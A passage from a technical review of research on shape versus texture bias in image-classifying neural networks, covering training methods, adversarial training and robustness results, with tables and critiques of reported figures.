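Girija modified a ResNet-50 in two ways. First, each training image randomly receives blur, speckle noise, a colour change or no alteration, and a side branch learns to tell which one from the network's deep features. A technique from domain-adversarial training, which Brochu also used, penalises the main network for keeping information that reveals the alteration. Second, the network classifies an image by comparing each region with five learned reference patterns, or prototypes, per class and averaging over the best-matching half of the regions.

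The penalty acts on traces of noise, blur and colour change. The ablations only partly support the assumption that it also suppresses natural textures such as fur. On cue-conflict images, adding the penalty alone to a ResNet-50 reduced texture answers from 55.1% to 48.2% but left shape answers at 19.1%. Adding prototypes alone raised texture answers to 62.8%. Only the combination reduced texture answers to 29.7% and raised shape answers to 29.8%.

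The paper reports that "texture bias" fell from 55.11% to 29.73%, but these figures are shares of all answers, including those that match neither shape nor texture. By the usual ratio, which excludes those answers, shape bias rose from 25.7% to 50.1%. More than half of that rise would have happened even if the model had not improved at naming shapes, because the drop in texture answers alone would have raised the ratio to 39.1%.

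The paper's only disturbance is speckle noise, which was also part of the training, added to cue-conflict images instead of natural photographs. The experiments therefore don't test robustness to unseen shifts in the ordinary sense. At the heaviest noise level, the modified network gave the shape answer on 48.1% of images and the ordinary ResNet-50 on 34.9%. The ordinary network's score rose from 19.1% without noise to 40.9% at a moderate level. It relied more on shape once noise had damaged the textures, even without special training, which fits Mummadi and colleagues' view that ordinary networks learn shape features but give them little weight.

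Clean accuracy fell from 99.06% to 98.16%, nearly doubling the number of errors on a test with only ten classes. The prototype network's figures are averages over five training runs, while the baseline's come from one.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the max pooling in a pretrained ResNeXt-50. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest response in each small window. They doubled the spacing between the positions each window samples, so a three-by-three window covers a five-by-five area while still reading nine values. They expected this to make the network combine information from a wider area. They kept the pretrained filters fixed and trained only the last layer on six small datasets.

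| Dataset | Normal spacing | Doubled spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards shape, but they ran no cue-conflict test and tested neither corruptions nor attacks. Wider spacing also gives the fixed filters inputs unlike those they were trained on, which could explain a general loss of accuracy even if the network still relied on the same cues. The drop on sketches is hard to reconcile with a stronger shape bias. A second network, trained on ImageNet with wider spacing in its convolutions, did better on sketches (57.6%) and much worse on dog breeds (45.0%). Wider spacing may therefore work when the filters can adapt to it, but with a large loss of accuracy on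 images whose classes differ in texture.

### Supervision from words and from brightness changes

Neither of the next two methods tells the network anything about texture. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used pretrained language models to supplement ordinary class labels. In their explicit version, a language model turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers. For every batch of $N$ images, the method computes how similar each pair of images is inside the vision network ($S_v$) and how similar the descriptions of their classes are ($S_l$), and adds a penalty for the difference:

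$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\|S_v - S_l\|^2$$

If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and aeroplanes, the penalty encourages the same pattern of similarity among the image features. The implicit version passes the image features through a fixed block from a language model, placed between the vision network and its classifier, and uses no descriptions.

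Both versions shifted answers towards shape on a cue-conflict set that the researchers made from TinyImageNet, though the paper shows the change only in a chart. It does test unseen shifts, using networks trained on TinyImageNet:

| Test | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, clean | 58.73% | 65.63% | 60.02% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.59% | 14.95% | 12.10% |
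| ImageNet-A | 1.92% | 2.94% | 2.37% |

Explicit guidance raised accuracy by 4.4 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on clean images, so much of the gain on renditions may come from a better classifier overall. The implicit networks' smaller gains are hard to attribute to guidance because those networks also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, explicit guidance beat ordinary training at every strength tested, while implicit guidance did so only at the higher ones. The paper doesn't test common corruptions.

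Kihara and colleagues used distillation to train a ResNet-34 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with both the labels and a teacher network's probabilities for each image as targets. The teacher was an existing ResNet-34 trained on a version of ImageNet that an event camera had recorded from a monitor. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they respond mainly to edges. The researchers describe the mix as 80% labels and 20% teacher, but they also multiply the teacher's part by nine, so the actual weights are 0.8 and 1.8.

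Shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. A student taught by an ordinary ResNet-34 had a shape bias of 21.4%, so distillation alone didn't cause the increase. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the architecture, and was 10.7 points for a ResNet-50.

Results on corrupted photographs were mixed. The event-taught student did better than the ordinary network on fog and JPEG compression. Its advantage on blur was small and sometimes reversed at high severity. It did worse on heavily pixelated images, and about as well or worse on the four kinds of noise. But it did much better on artificial noise confined to the finest detail, with 57.5% accuracy against 44.3%. Kihara and colleagues say the two kinds of noise gave different results because ordinary noise also disturbs the low and middle frequencies, which carry most of the edge information that the student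 uses.

### Whether bigger shape gains bring bigger robustness gains

The table collects the changes for each method, in percentage points unless it says otherwise. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative Dropout | — | +0.4 (mildest severity) | +0.2 |
| Conflict images with both labels | — | 8.3% better on ImageNet-C, measure unspecified | +1.2% |
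| Texture-penalised prototypes | +24.3 | — | −0.9 (ten classes) |
| Wider max-pooling | — | — | −12.8 to +1.7 by dataset |
| Explicit language guidance | Rise, chart only | — | +6.9 (TinyImageNet) |
| Implicit language guidance | Rise, chart only | — | +1.3 (TinyImageNet) |
| Event-camera teacher | +16.3 | Mixed, charts only | −4.2 |

The table doesn't report both shape bias and corruption accuracy for any method, so it can't show whether one predicts the other. Two studies that compared several training methods under the same conditions come closer to answering that question.

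Benarous and colleagues pretrained networks on six sets of computer-generated images, including fractals and the output of untrained image generators, then trained only a new last layer on TinyImageNet. They measured shape bias by checking whether a cue-conflict image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space shared its shape or its texture. Images from a generator with random weights produced the highest shape bias, and the researchers suspected this was because the images were smooth and had little texture to learn. The best accuracy on TinyImageNet came instead from the set they considered most diverse, which was derived from 21,000 graphics programs. This agrees with the variety explanation, although classifying small photographs after training on synthetic images is a different problem from classifying foggy images.

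Kihara and colleagues trained several ResNet-34s and tested them all for shape bias, for accuracy under the finest-detail noise, and on ImageNet-Sketch:

| Training | Shape bias | Fine noise | Sketches | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 21.2% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 73.9% |
| Gaussian noise added | 25.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% | 74.4% |
| Edge-map teacher and labels | 27.0% | 35.6% | 27.9% | 71.2% |
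| Event teacher and labels | 37.5% | 57.5% | 28.1% | 69.7% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 42.8% | 61.8% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| Event teacher only | 48.7% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 53.5% |

Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy is 0.31 for fine noise and 0.43 for sketches, too weak to rule out chance with so few networks. The noise-trained network gained 13.9 points of accuracy on fine noise, though its shape bias rose by less than five points. The network with the edge-map teacher lost 8.7 points on fine noise, though its shape bias rose slightly more.

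Shape bias better predicts how much accuracy a network loses when noise is added. The photograph-only network lost 29.6 points and the network with the event teacher alone lost 7.7, and the rank correlation between higher shape bias and smaller loss is 0.83. Including the adversarially trained network from the same study raises the correlation to 0.89, which is unlikely to be chance for seven networks. Part of the correlation is an artefact, because a network that starts at 53.5% accuracy has less to lose. The rest probably reflects less reliance on the finest detail, since the event-taught student showed no such advantage on the broader noise in ImageNet-C.

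Even the advantage on fine noise depended on how the researchers trained the baseline. When they retrained the ordinary network and the event-taught student for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation, the ordinary network's accuracy under fine noise rose to 50.7%, and the student's fell to 49.7%. The student was still 2.0 points more accurate on sketches, but 5.1 points less accurate on clean images.

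## What adversarial training does to shape reliance

Hiding texture from a network, penalising the use of texture or adding a second teacher raised shape bias to about 50% at most. Adversarial training raises a ResNet-50's shape bias from about 22% to about 70%, although its objective has no term for shape or texture. It also makes the network much harder to attack. Zhang and Zhu (2019) reported an early version of this result in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* and thought that the shift towards shape partly explained the robustness. Alternatively, adversarial training may produce both effects without the shape reliance contributing to the robustness.

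### One step of adversarial training

In Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula, the inner part searches for the worst permitted change to each image and the outer part trains the network on the result. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, limited the change to a length of 3 in the $\ell_2$ norm and searched for it with PGD. One iteration of their training goes like this:

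1. Take a batch of 256 photographs with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and move each photograph a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises its loss fastest.
3. If a photograph is now more than 3 away from the original, pull it back to a distance of 3. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, with the original labels, and change the weights to reduce it.

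Steps 2 and 3 follow the earlier PGD formula, with the gradient scaled to length 1 in place of its sign:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.5\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_2}\right)$$

Seven steps of 0.5 can cover a distance of 3.5, which is enough to reach the attack's limit of 3. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image shifts each value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual because each of the seven attack steps needs a gradient, as does the weight update.

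Step 4 treats the altered photographs as fixed, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has found the true maximum, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image. PGD may not find the true maximum, so the justification is only approximate.

The effect of adversarial training on shape reliance depends on what the attacker can change, as the two-cue model illustrates. There, the attacker can push the texture cue by 2, which moves its mean to zero, but the shape cue by only 0.2. Texture therefore carries no information on attacked examples, and the weights that minimise the worst-case loss are (1, 0), which use shape alone. Adversarial training would raise shape bias from 9.0% to 84.1% and lower clean accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%. If the attacker could instead push shape by 1 and texture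 by 0.2, adversarial training would produce a classifier that uses texture alone.

### Three networks before and after

Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet for 90 epochs, using only adversarial images, and compared them with the ordinary versions. The test attack used the same settings as the training attack.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shape bias |
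|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.52% | 0.18% | 26.39% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 39.83% | 22.27% | 65.32% |
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.78% | 0.08% | 25.08% |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 43.57% | 31.23% | 65.56% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13% | 0.35% | 22.20% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57.90% | 36.11% | 70.36% |

Average shape bias rose from 24.6% to 67.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 17 to 26 points. Shape bias is the share of shape and texture matches that are shape matches, so it can rise just because a less accurate network names fewer textures. Chen and colleagues don't report the two counts separately, but the six networks matched either the shape or the texture on 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images. The ordinary ResNet-50 therefore named the shape on at most about 195 images (16%) and the robust one on at least about 471 (39%), so most of the rise is not just a result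 of naming fewer textures.

They then distorted ImageNet's test photographs. For each architecture they used only the photographs that both versions classified correctly before distortion, which left 17,693 of the 50,000 for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50. This selection isolates the harm done by the distortion, but it also favours the robust networks because it excludes the many photographs that only they misclassify even without distortion.

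Besides ImageNet-C, the tests included photographs with shuffled tiles, stylised photographs, photographs reduced to pure black and white, and filled silhouettes. The last three alter or remove texture. An answer for a silhouette counted as correct if it fell in the right one of 16 broad categories.

| Test images | AlexNet | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, robust |
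|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 35.06% | 44.94% | 58.27% | 38.76% | 56.92% | 48.80% |
| Shuffled tiles | 34.59% | 16.92% | 49.74% | 31.15% | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Stylised | 6.31% | 9.11% | 13.74% | 12.54% | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Black and white | 20.08% | 35.25% | 43.48% | 44.55% | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 7.72% | 9.30% | 10.17% | 24.12% | 3.95% | 22.30% |

Shuffling the tiles hurt the robust networks far more than the standard ones, and the robust networks did better in eight of the nine comparisons on images without normal texture. Both results suggest that they rely more on shape, although even the robust ResNet-50 misclassified almost four in five silhouettes.

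Chen and colleagues' summary of the table leaves out two exceptions. They write that robust networks did no better than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C, but the robust AlexNet did almost 10 points better. They also write that robust networks did better on all three sets of texture-free images, but the robust GoogLeNet did worse on stylised ones.

Their appendix gives accuracy for each corruption, and these figures explain most of the disagreement between architectures. The noise row below averages the figures for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

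| Corruption | AlexNet | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 10.1% | 53.7% | 49.7% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 39.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 22.5% | 42.9% | 22.4% | 42.8% | 24.9% | 50.9% |
| JPEG compression | 72.7% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| Fog | 27.7% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 3.7% |
| Reduced contrast | 18.1% | 1.9% | 79.0% | 22.3% | 61.5% | 3.4% |

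Fog and reduced contrast account for about 90% of the robust ResNet-50's loss in accuracy. On the other 13 corruptions, it averages 54.9%, against 56.0% for the ordinary network. Nearly 90% of AlexNet's gain comes from the three kinds of noise.

Reducing contrast leaves every outline in place, yet the shape-biased ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 61.5% to 3.4%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that shape reliance protects against corruption. The frequency account fits the result better, because it predicts that adversarial training lowers accuracy on low-frequency corruptions.

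### Other architectures, norms and datasets

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, checked whether the result depends on the $\ell_2$ norm or on convolution. They took ImageNet networks that others had trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks at a range of budgets and tested them on the 17 image sets that Golpayegani and colleagues later used. The networks included three ResNets and XCiT, a family of vision transformers.

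The cue-conflict score here is shape match, so it is lower than the usual ratio. It includes the 80 images whose shape and texture agree. The robust networks in the table were trained with a perturbation budget of 3 in $\ell_2$ or 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Shape match | Silhouettes | Stylised | Contrast changes | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
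| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.80% | 17.42% | 48.12% | 34.38% | 83.62% | 37.97% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ | 62.83% | 43.98% | 60.62% | 41.75% | 32.12% | 26.09% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ | 63.86% | 43.05% | 58.75% | 43.25% | 29.25% | 26.25% |
| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 81.97% | 25.55% | 61.88% | 57.75% | 98.88% | 55.62% |
| XCiT-S12, $\ell_\infty$ | 72.34% | 46.80% | 63.75% | 48.75% | 47.62% | 40.47% |
| People | — | 77.55% | 75.31% | 47.12% | 66.09% | 55.37% |

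Training against attacks in either norm raised shape match by about the same amount, and the transformer's shape match rose too. Shape match kept rising with the training budget but stayed far below the human figure. The networks benefited little on other test sets. For the ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, average accuracy over the 16 sets other than cue conflict fell from 56.3% to 53.9%. Gavrikov and colleagues found losses on contrast, rotation and noise in every architecture, with the largest in the transformers. The transformer also got worse at stylised images while giving more shape answers, which the authors could not explain.

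Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying ordinary photographs, but this alone doesn't produce the change in cue use. In experiments on Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and Zhu compared adversarially trained networks with a ResNet-18 deliberately underfitted on normal images to about the same clean accuracy. On stylised versions of the Caltech photographs that each network had classified correctly, the normally trained network scored 16.83%, the underfitted one 9.75% and the nine adversarially trained ones between 19.75% and 22.53%.

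They also raised the saturation of test images, which in their usage means pushing every pixel value towards black or white. A value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\frac{\text{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + 1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 8$ a grey of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at $p = 1024$ it becomes 0.998, so raising $p$ removes fine shading but keeps contours. As $p$ grew, the adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than the normally trained ones, and those more resistant to PGD lost the least. When Zhang and Zhu lowered $p$ instead, which fades the image towards uniform grey, all the networks got worse at a similar rate.

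Spatially transformed attacks, which move parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values within a budget, were an exception to the pattern. Networks that Zhang and Zhu trained against these attacks resisted PGD no better than ordinary networks. Their salience maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an answer, also differed from the sparse, contour-following maps of PGD-trained networks. This fits the two-cue model, in which the changes an attacker can make determine which cue stays reliable, but Zhang and Zhu did not run a texture test on these networks.

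### Smoother filters and simpler neurons

Chen and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes a network's filters smoother, and that smooth filters block fine noise. They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is lower for smoother patterns. With adversarial training, the average total variation of the convolutional filters fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. When they added mild Gaussian noise to photographs, the first layer's responses became rougher in the ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed in the adversarially trained one.

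This explains the robust AlexNet's large gain on noise, but the explanation doesn't carry over well to other networks. In ResNet-50, average total variation rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, although the first-layer filters looked smoother. The robust GoogLeNet has smoother filters than the ordinary one but about half its accuracy on noisy photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues' robust networks also all did worse on uniform noise.

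Better evidence supports a broader claim, that robust networks depend on low spatial frequencies. Zhang and Zhu filtered Caltech-256 photographs and tested networks on the filtered images. With only the low frequencies left, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 15.8% accuracy and a PGD-trained one kept 71.1%. With only the high frequencies left, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the PGD-trained one 3.6%.

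Gavrikov and colleagues use this to explain the shape bias. Textures contain high frequencies and global shapes need low ones, so a network that stops relying on high frequencies should follow shape more often. They also argue that adversarial examples have nearly the same frequency content as clean photographs, so adversarial training should not help with images whose frequency content is very different. Their table only partly supports this. The results for contrast and noise match the prediction, but the paper lists low-pass filtered images among the consistent losses, and the ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks improved on those (from 38.98% to 40.31%). The same network lost almost five points on false-colour images, which the paper lists among the cases without a loss.

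*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on vision transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. Ignoring fine detail should therefore give a transformer little protection, yet adversarial training makes transformers both more robust and more reliant on shape.

Chen and colleagues also used Network Dissection to examine individual channels, the outputs of single filters. This method labels each channel with the human concept whose marked regions in a set of pictures best match the places where the channel responds strongly. After adversarial training, the networks had fewer channels for objects and parts, despite their shape bias. In GoogLeNet, object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%, while colour detectors rose by 102% and texture detectors by 34%. AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and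 40 more for sky. Robust AlexNet channels also responded to fewer concepts, 22.4 on average against 26.1. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this leaves an attacker fewer inputs to exploit.

A network can answer by shape while most of its parts respond to stripes and colours. To find out how, researchers switched off one channel at a time and counted how many of the network's shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images changed. Switching off an AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled", which responds to round things such as clocks and car wheels, changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers. Switching off another, labelled "cobwebbed", changed 3 shape answers and 17 texture answers.

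On average, texture channels in the ordinary AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, the two counts were about equal for texture, object and colour channels. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust channels are general-purpose detectors of simple features, with no special role for shape. That seems right, but the comparison between networks is weak because the ordinary AlexNet gives almost three texture answers for every shape answer, so it has many more texture answers to lose.

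### A wider frequency channel

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* that networks with a high shape bias differ in how they use spatial frequency, which suggests that shape bias doesn't come from one particular way of using it. They showed 14 people and 76 networks grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs covered with noise from a single octave, a band whose top frequency is twice its bottom one. For each of seven bands, they found how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the results, and its width measures the range of frequencies the person or network relies on.

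People's channel was 1.00 octave wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the highest frequency in the widest channel was about 63 times the lowest. Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and width alone accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias. People had the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias, consistent with this trend.

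In other networks, a narrower channel goes with greater shape reliance, but adversarial training does not follow this pattern. The set included a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in training budget, from 0 to 5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. As the budget increased, resistance to attack rose steadily and the channel generally widened, moving away from the human width, although it was widest at a budget of 1. Gavrikov and colleagues found that shape answers also increase with the budget, so adversarial training must raise shape reliance by some means other than narrowing the channel.

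Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but they acknowledge that they hadn't shown a causal link. Their adversarially trained networks provide little support for this idea, because those with wider channels tended to resist attack better.

### Whether the networks use shape more

The cue-conflict test may exaggerate the effect. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a test built from 6,000 images, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (such as brain coral). Each image isolates one cue, and a network may choose among all its labels. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank the network gives the correct label, so a correct label ranked second scores 0.5. Shape preference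 is the shape score divided by the sum of both scores.

One study compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. On the cue-conflict images, the robust networks had a significantly higher shape preference ($p = 0.00005$). On the new images the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.489$), and adversarial training did not improve the score for either cue.

This is the strongest challenge to the finding, but Kim and colleagues assumed from the start that adversarial training should not affect either cue, and they counted the null result as evidence that their test works. The same result therefore can't be independent evidence about adversarial training. It also doesn't explain why robust networks do better on silhouettes, which have no texture and are made without style transfer. A robust ResNet-50 gained about 12 points on silhouettes in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests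 and 18 in Chen and colleagues'.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Adversarial training makes a network worse at recognition overall, so its shape score on clean, easy images could stay flat even as it relies less on texture when shape and texture conflict. It is safer to say that these networks follow shape more often than texture when the two conflict, and perform better when texture is missing. It is less clear whether they have become better at recognising shape.

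### Which way the cause runs

Chen and colleagues trained each pair of networks with the same architecture and photographs, and the main difference was that one network was trained on attacked images. This is good evidence that adversarial training causes the change in cue-conflict answers, and the budget series strengthens it. But none of this shows that following shape makes a network hard to attack.

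Zhang and Zhu asked whether texture-invariant networks might resist attack without adversarial training, and their tables partly answer the question. Some of their networks were trained against the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and networks trained this way sometimes resist that attack but no stronger one. The figures below are for ResNet-18s on Tiny ImageNet, attacked using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

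| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.02% | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Single-step attack, 4/255 | 63.43% | 0.13% | 20.22% |
| Single-step attack, 8/255 | 66.21% | 0.01% | 15.07% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 69.42% | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 54.42% | 14.25% | 18.81% |

Both single-step networks had at least twice the ordinary network's accuracy on stylised images but essentially no resistance to PGD. The network trained with a PGD budget of 1/255 handled changes of style almost as well as the one trained at 8/255, though it may well withstand attacks within its smaller budget. These results suggest that a network can become much less dependent on texture and still fail under a strong attack. However, stylised accuracy is only a proxy for shape bias, and on Caltech-256 the single-step networks did gain some resistance to PGD (15%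 and 20%).

Research on spatial frequency shows the risk of inferring a mechanism from a correlation. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that become more robust when they are also trained to make their internal responses resemble recordings from the human visual cortex. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the narrow band of frequencies that people use, and 0.87 with reliance on low frequencies.

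Shao and colleagues then tried to make networks robust by directly changing which frequencies they used. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with copies that kept the alignment of the wave patterns, which determines where edges fall, only inside a chosen frequency band. Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards low frequencies helped a little, even though it changed their frequency use far more than the brain-guided training had. Shao and colleagues concluded that the change in frequency use was probably a by-product of whatever made the networks robust. They didn't study shape bias, but it could also be a by-product in adversarially trained networks.

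Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found that adversarial training did not bring networks close to human shape bias. The networks they trained with PGD, at budgets up to 4/255, did well against gradient attacks related to the one in training. They also trained networks without adversarial examples, on images that start out blurred, faint and grey and sharpen over time as an infant's sight does. This raised both shape bias and accuracy under PGD. Under heavy impulse noise, these networks had about twice the accuracy of the PGD-trained ones, and their training took less than a quarter of the computing time.

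That doesn't establish that shape reliance protects networks either, because blurring and fading the training images changes more than shape bias. None of these studies tested the question directly. A direct test would train a network adversarially while keeping its shape bias at the ordinary level, for instance by adding images in which only texture predicts the label, and then measure how much resistance to attack remained.

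## Whether shape-biased models withstand adversarial attacks

Adversarial training makes networks follow shape more often, but following shape does not necessarily make a network more robust to attack. The stylised networks from 2019 allow a test of this because they follow shape without adversarial training. If shape reliance protects a network, they should resist attack better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

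Shape-biased models might withstand small adversarial attacks because these attacks leave an object's outline looking the same. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) starts from the premise that shape "remains largely invariant to imperceptible adversarial perturbations". That is true for a person looking at the picture, but less clear for a network, which computes its answer from pixel values.

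### Why a visible outline may not protect a network

An outline is roughly a jump in brightness between neighbouring pixels. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, an attacker can raise one pixel by 4 levels and lower its neighbour by 4, which changes the jump by at most 8. A black cat against a white wall might have a jump of 100 levels, and at least 92 would remain after the attack. A white cat on a pale sofa might have a jump of only 6, which the attacker can erase or reverse. The attacker can also draw faint new edges in smooth areas.

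Many tiny changes can also add up. Let $m(x)$ be the network's margin on image $x$, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network answers correctly while $m$ is positive. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, the largest drop an attacker can cause is roughly

$$\Delta m \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The sum covers every pixel value $x_i$. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 of them, so if the average slope is only 0.001, a budget of 4/255 lowers the margin by about 2.4. Pixels on a contour count towards the sum just as pixels in the fur do. The cue-conflict test measures which class a network chooses for hybrid images, not how steeply the margin changes with the pixels, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be easy to attack.

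The same holds in the two-cue model. The shape-only classifier kept 78.8% accuracy under attack because the attacker could push the shape cue by only 0.2. If the attacker could push it by 2, accuracy would fall to $\Phi(1-2)$, or 15.9%, while shape bias would still be 84.1%. Ordinary training on stylised images penalises the use of texture but not fragile ways of computing shape.

### Stylised networks under PGD

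Gavrikov and Keuper attacked ResNet-50s with 40 steps of PGD on ImageNet's test photographs. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was only 0.5/255, half a brightness level, because networks without adversarial training are easy to fool. Their collection includes the 2019 networks and three that Li and colleagues trained with cue-conflict images, labelled by shape, by texture or by both. The shape biases of the first four networks below come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

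| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| SIN only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 35% | 74.6% | 22.5% |
| Both, then ImageNet | 21% | 76.7% | 21.2% |
| Conflict images, shape labels | 28% | 76.2% | 25.2% |
| Conflict images, texture labels | 20% | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| Conflict images, both labels | 26% | 76.9% | 26.0% |
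| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 0.01 | 22% | 75.7% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% |

The most shape-biased network is the easiest to attack. Its low clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because it also keeps a smaller share of that accuracy under attack than the ordinary network does (20% versus 24%). Joint training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) and ImageNet raises accuracy under attack by 4.1 points over ordinary training. But the network that was then trained further on ImageNet alone keeps 2.8 of those points, even though its shape bias is no higher than the ordinary network's.

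Li and colleagues' networks offer better evidence that shape bias helps. The shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks trained on the same kind of hybrid image, so they saw a similar variety of styles and differed mainly in whether they were rewarded for identifying shape or texture. The shape-labelled network was 8.4 points more accurate under PGD than the texture-labelled one, which suggests that rewarding shape helps a little, although the network that had to name both cues did just as well.

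All these gains are small next to those from adversarial training. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of only 0.01, which would change each pixel value by less than a hundredth of an intensity level if spread evenly, raised PGD accuracy by almost 12 points over a matching ordinary network but barely changed shape bias. The networks with the highest PGD accuracy in the collection were all adversarially trained.

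The attack may overstate the robustness of every network in the table. The paper gives a step size of 2/255, four times the perturbation budget, so each step moves a pixel value to one end of its permitted range and never to a point in between. An attack with smaller steps might cause more errors.

Three similar networks ranked in the same order under a different attack. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50s with PGD(3), presumably three-step PGD, at budgets of 3/32 and 3/16. These must be $\ell_2$ lengths, since an $\ell_\infty$ change of 3/32, about 24 brightness levels, would defeat an undefended network almost completely.

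| Training | Accuracy at the smaller budget | Accuracy at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| SIN only | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 53.9% | 38.5% |

Networks trained on both kinds of image are less sensitive to attack, as Utrera and colleagues report, but the protection is small. The joint network loses 15.4 points when the attack budget doubles. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, an attacker could cancel the network's 3.8-point advantage by raising the larger budget by about an eighth. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 36% accuracy against a seven-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which is 16 times as large.

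### One pattern for every photograph

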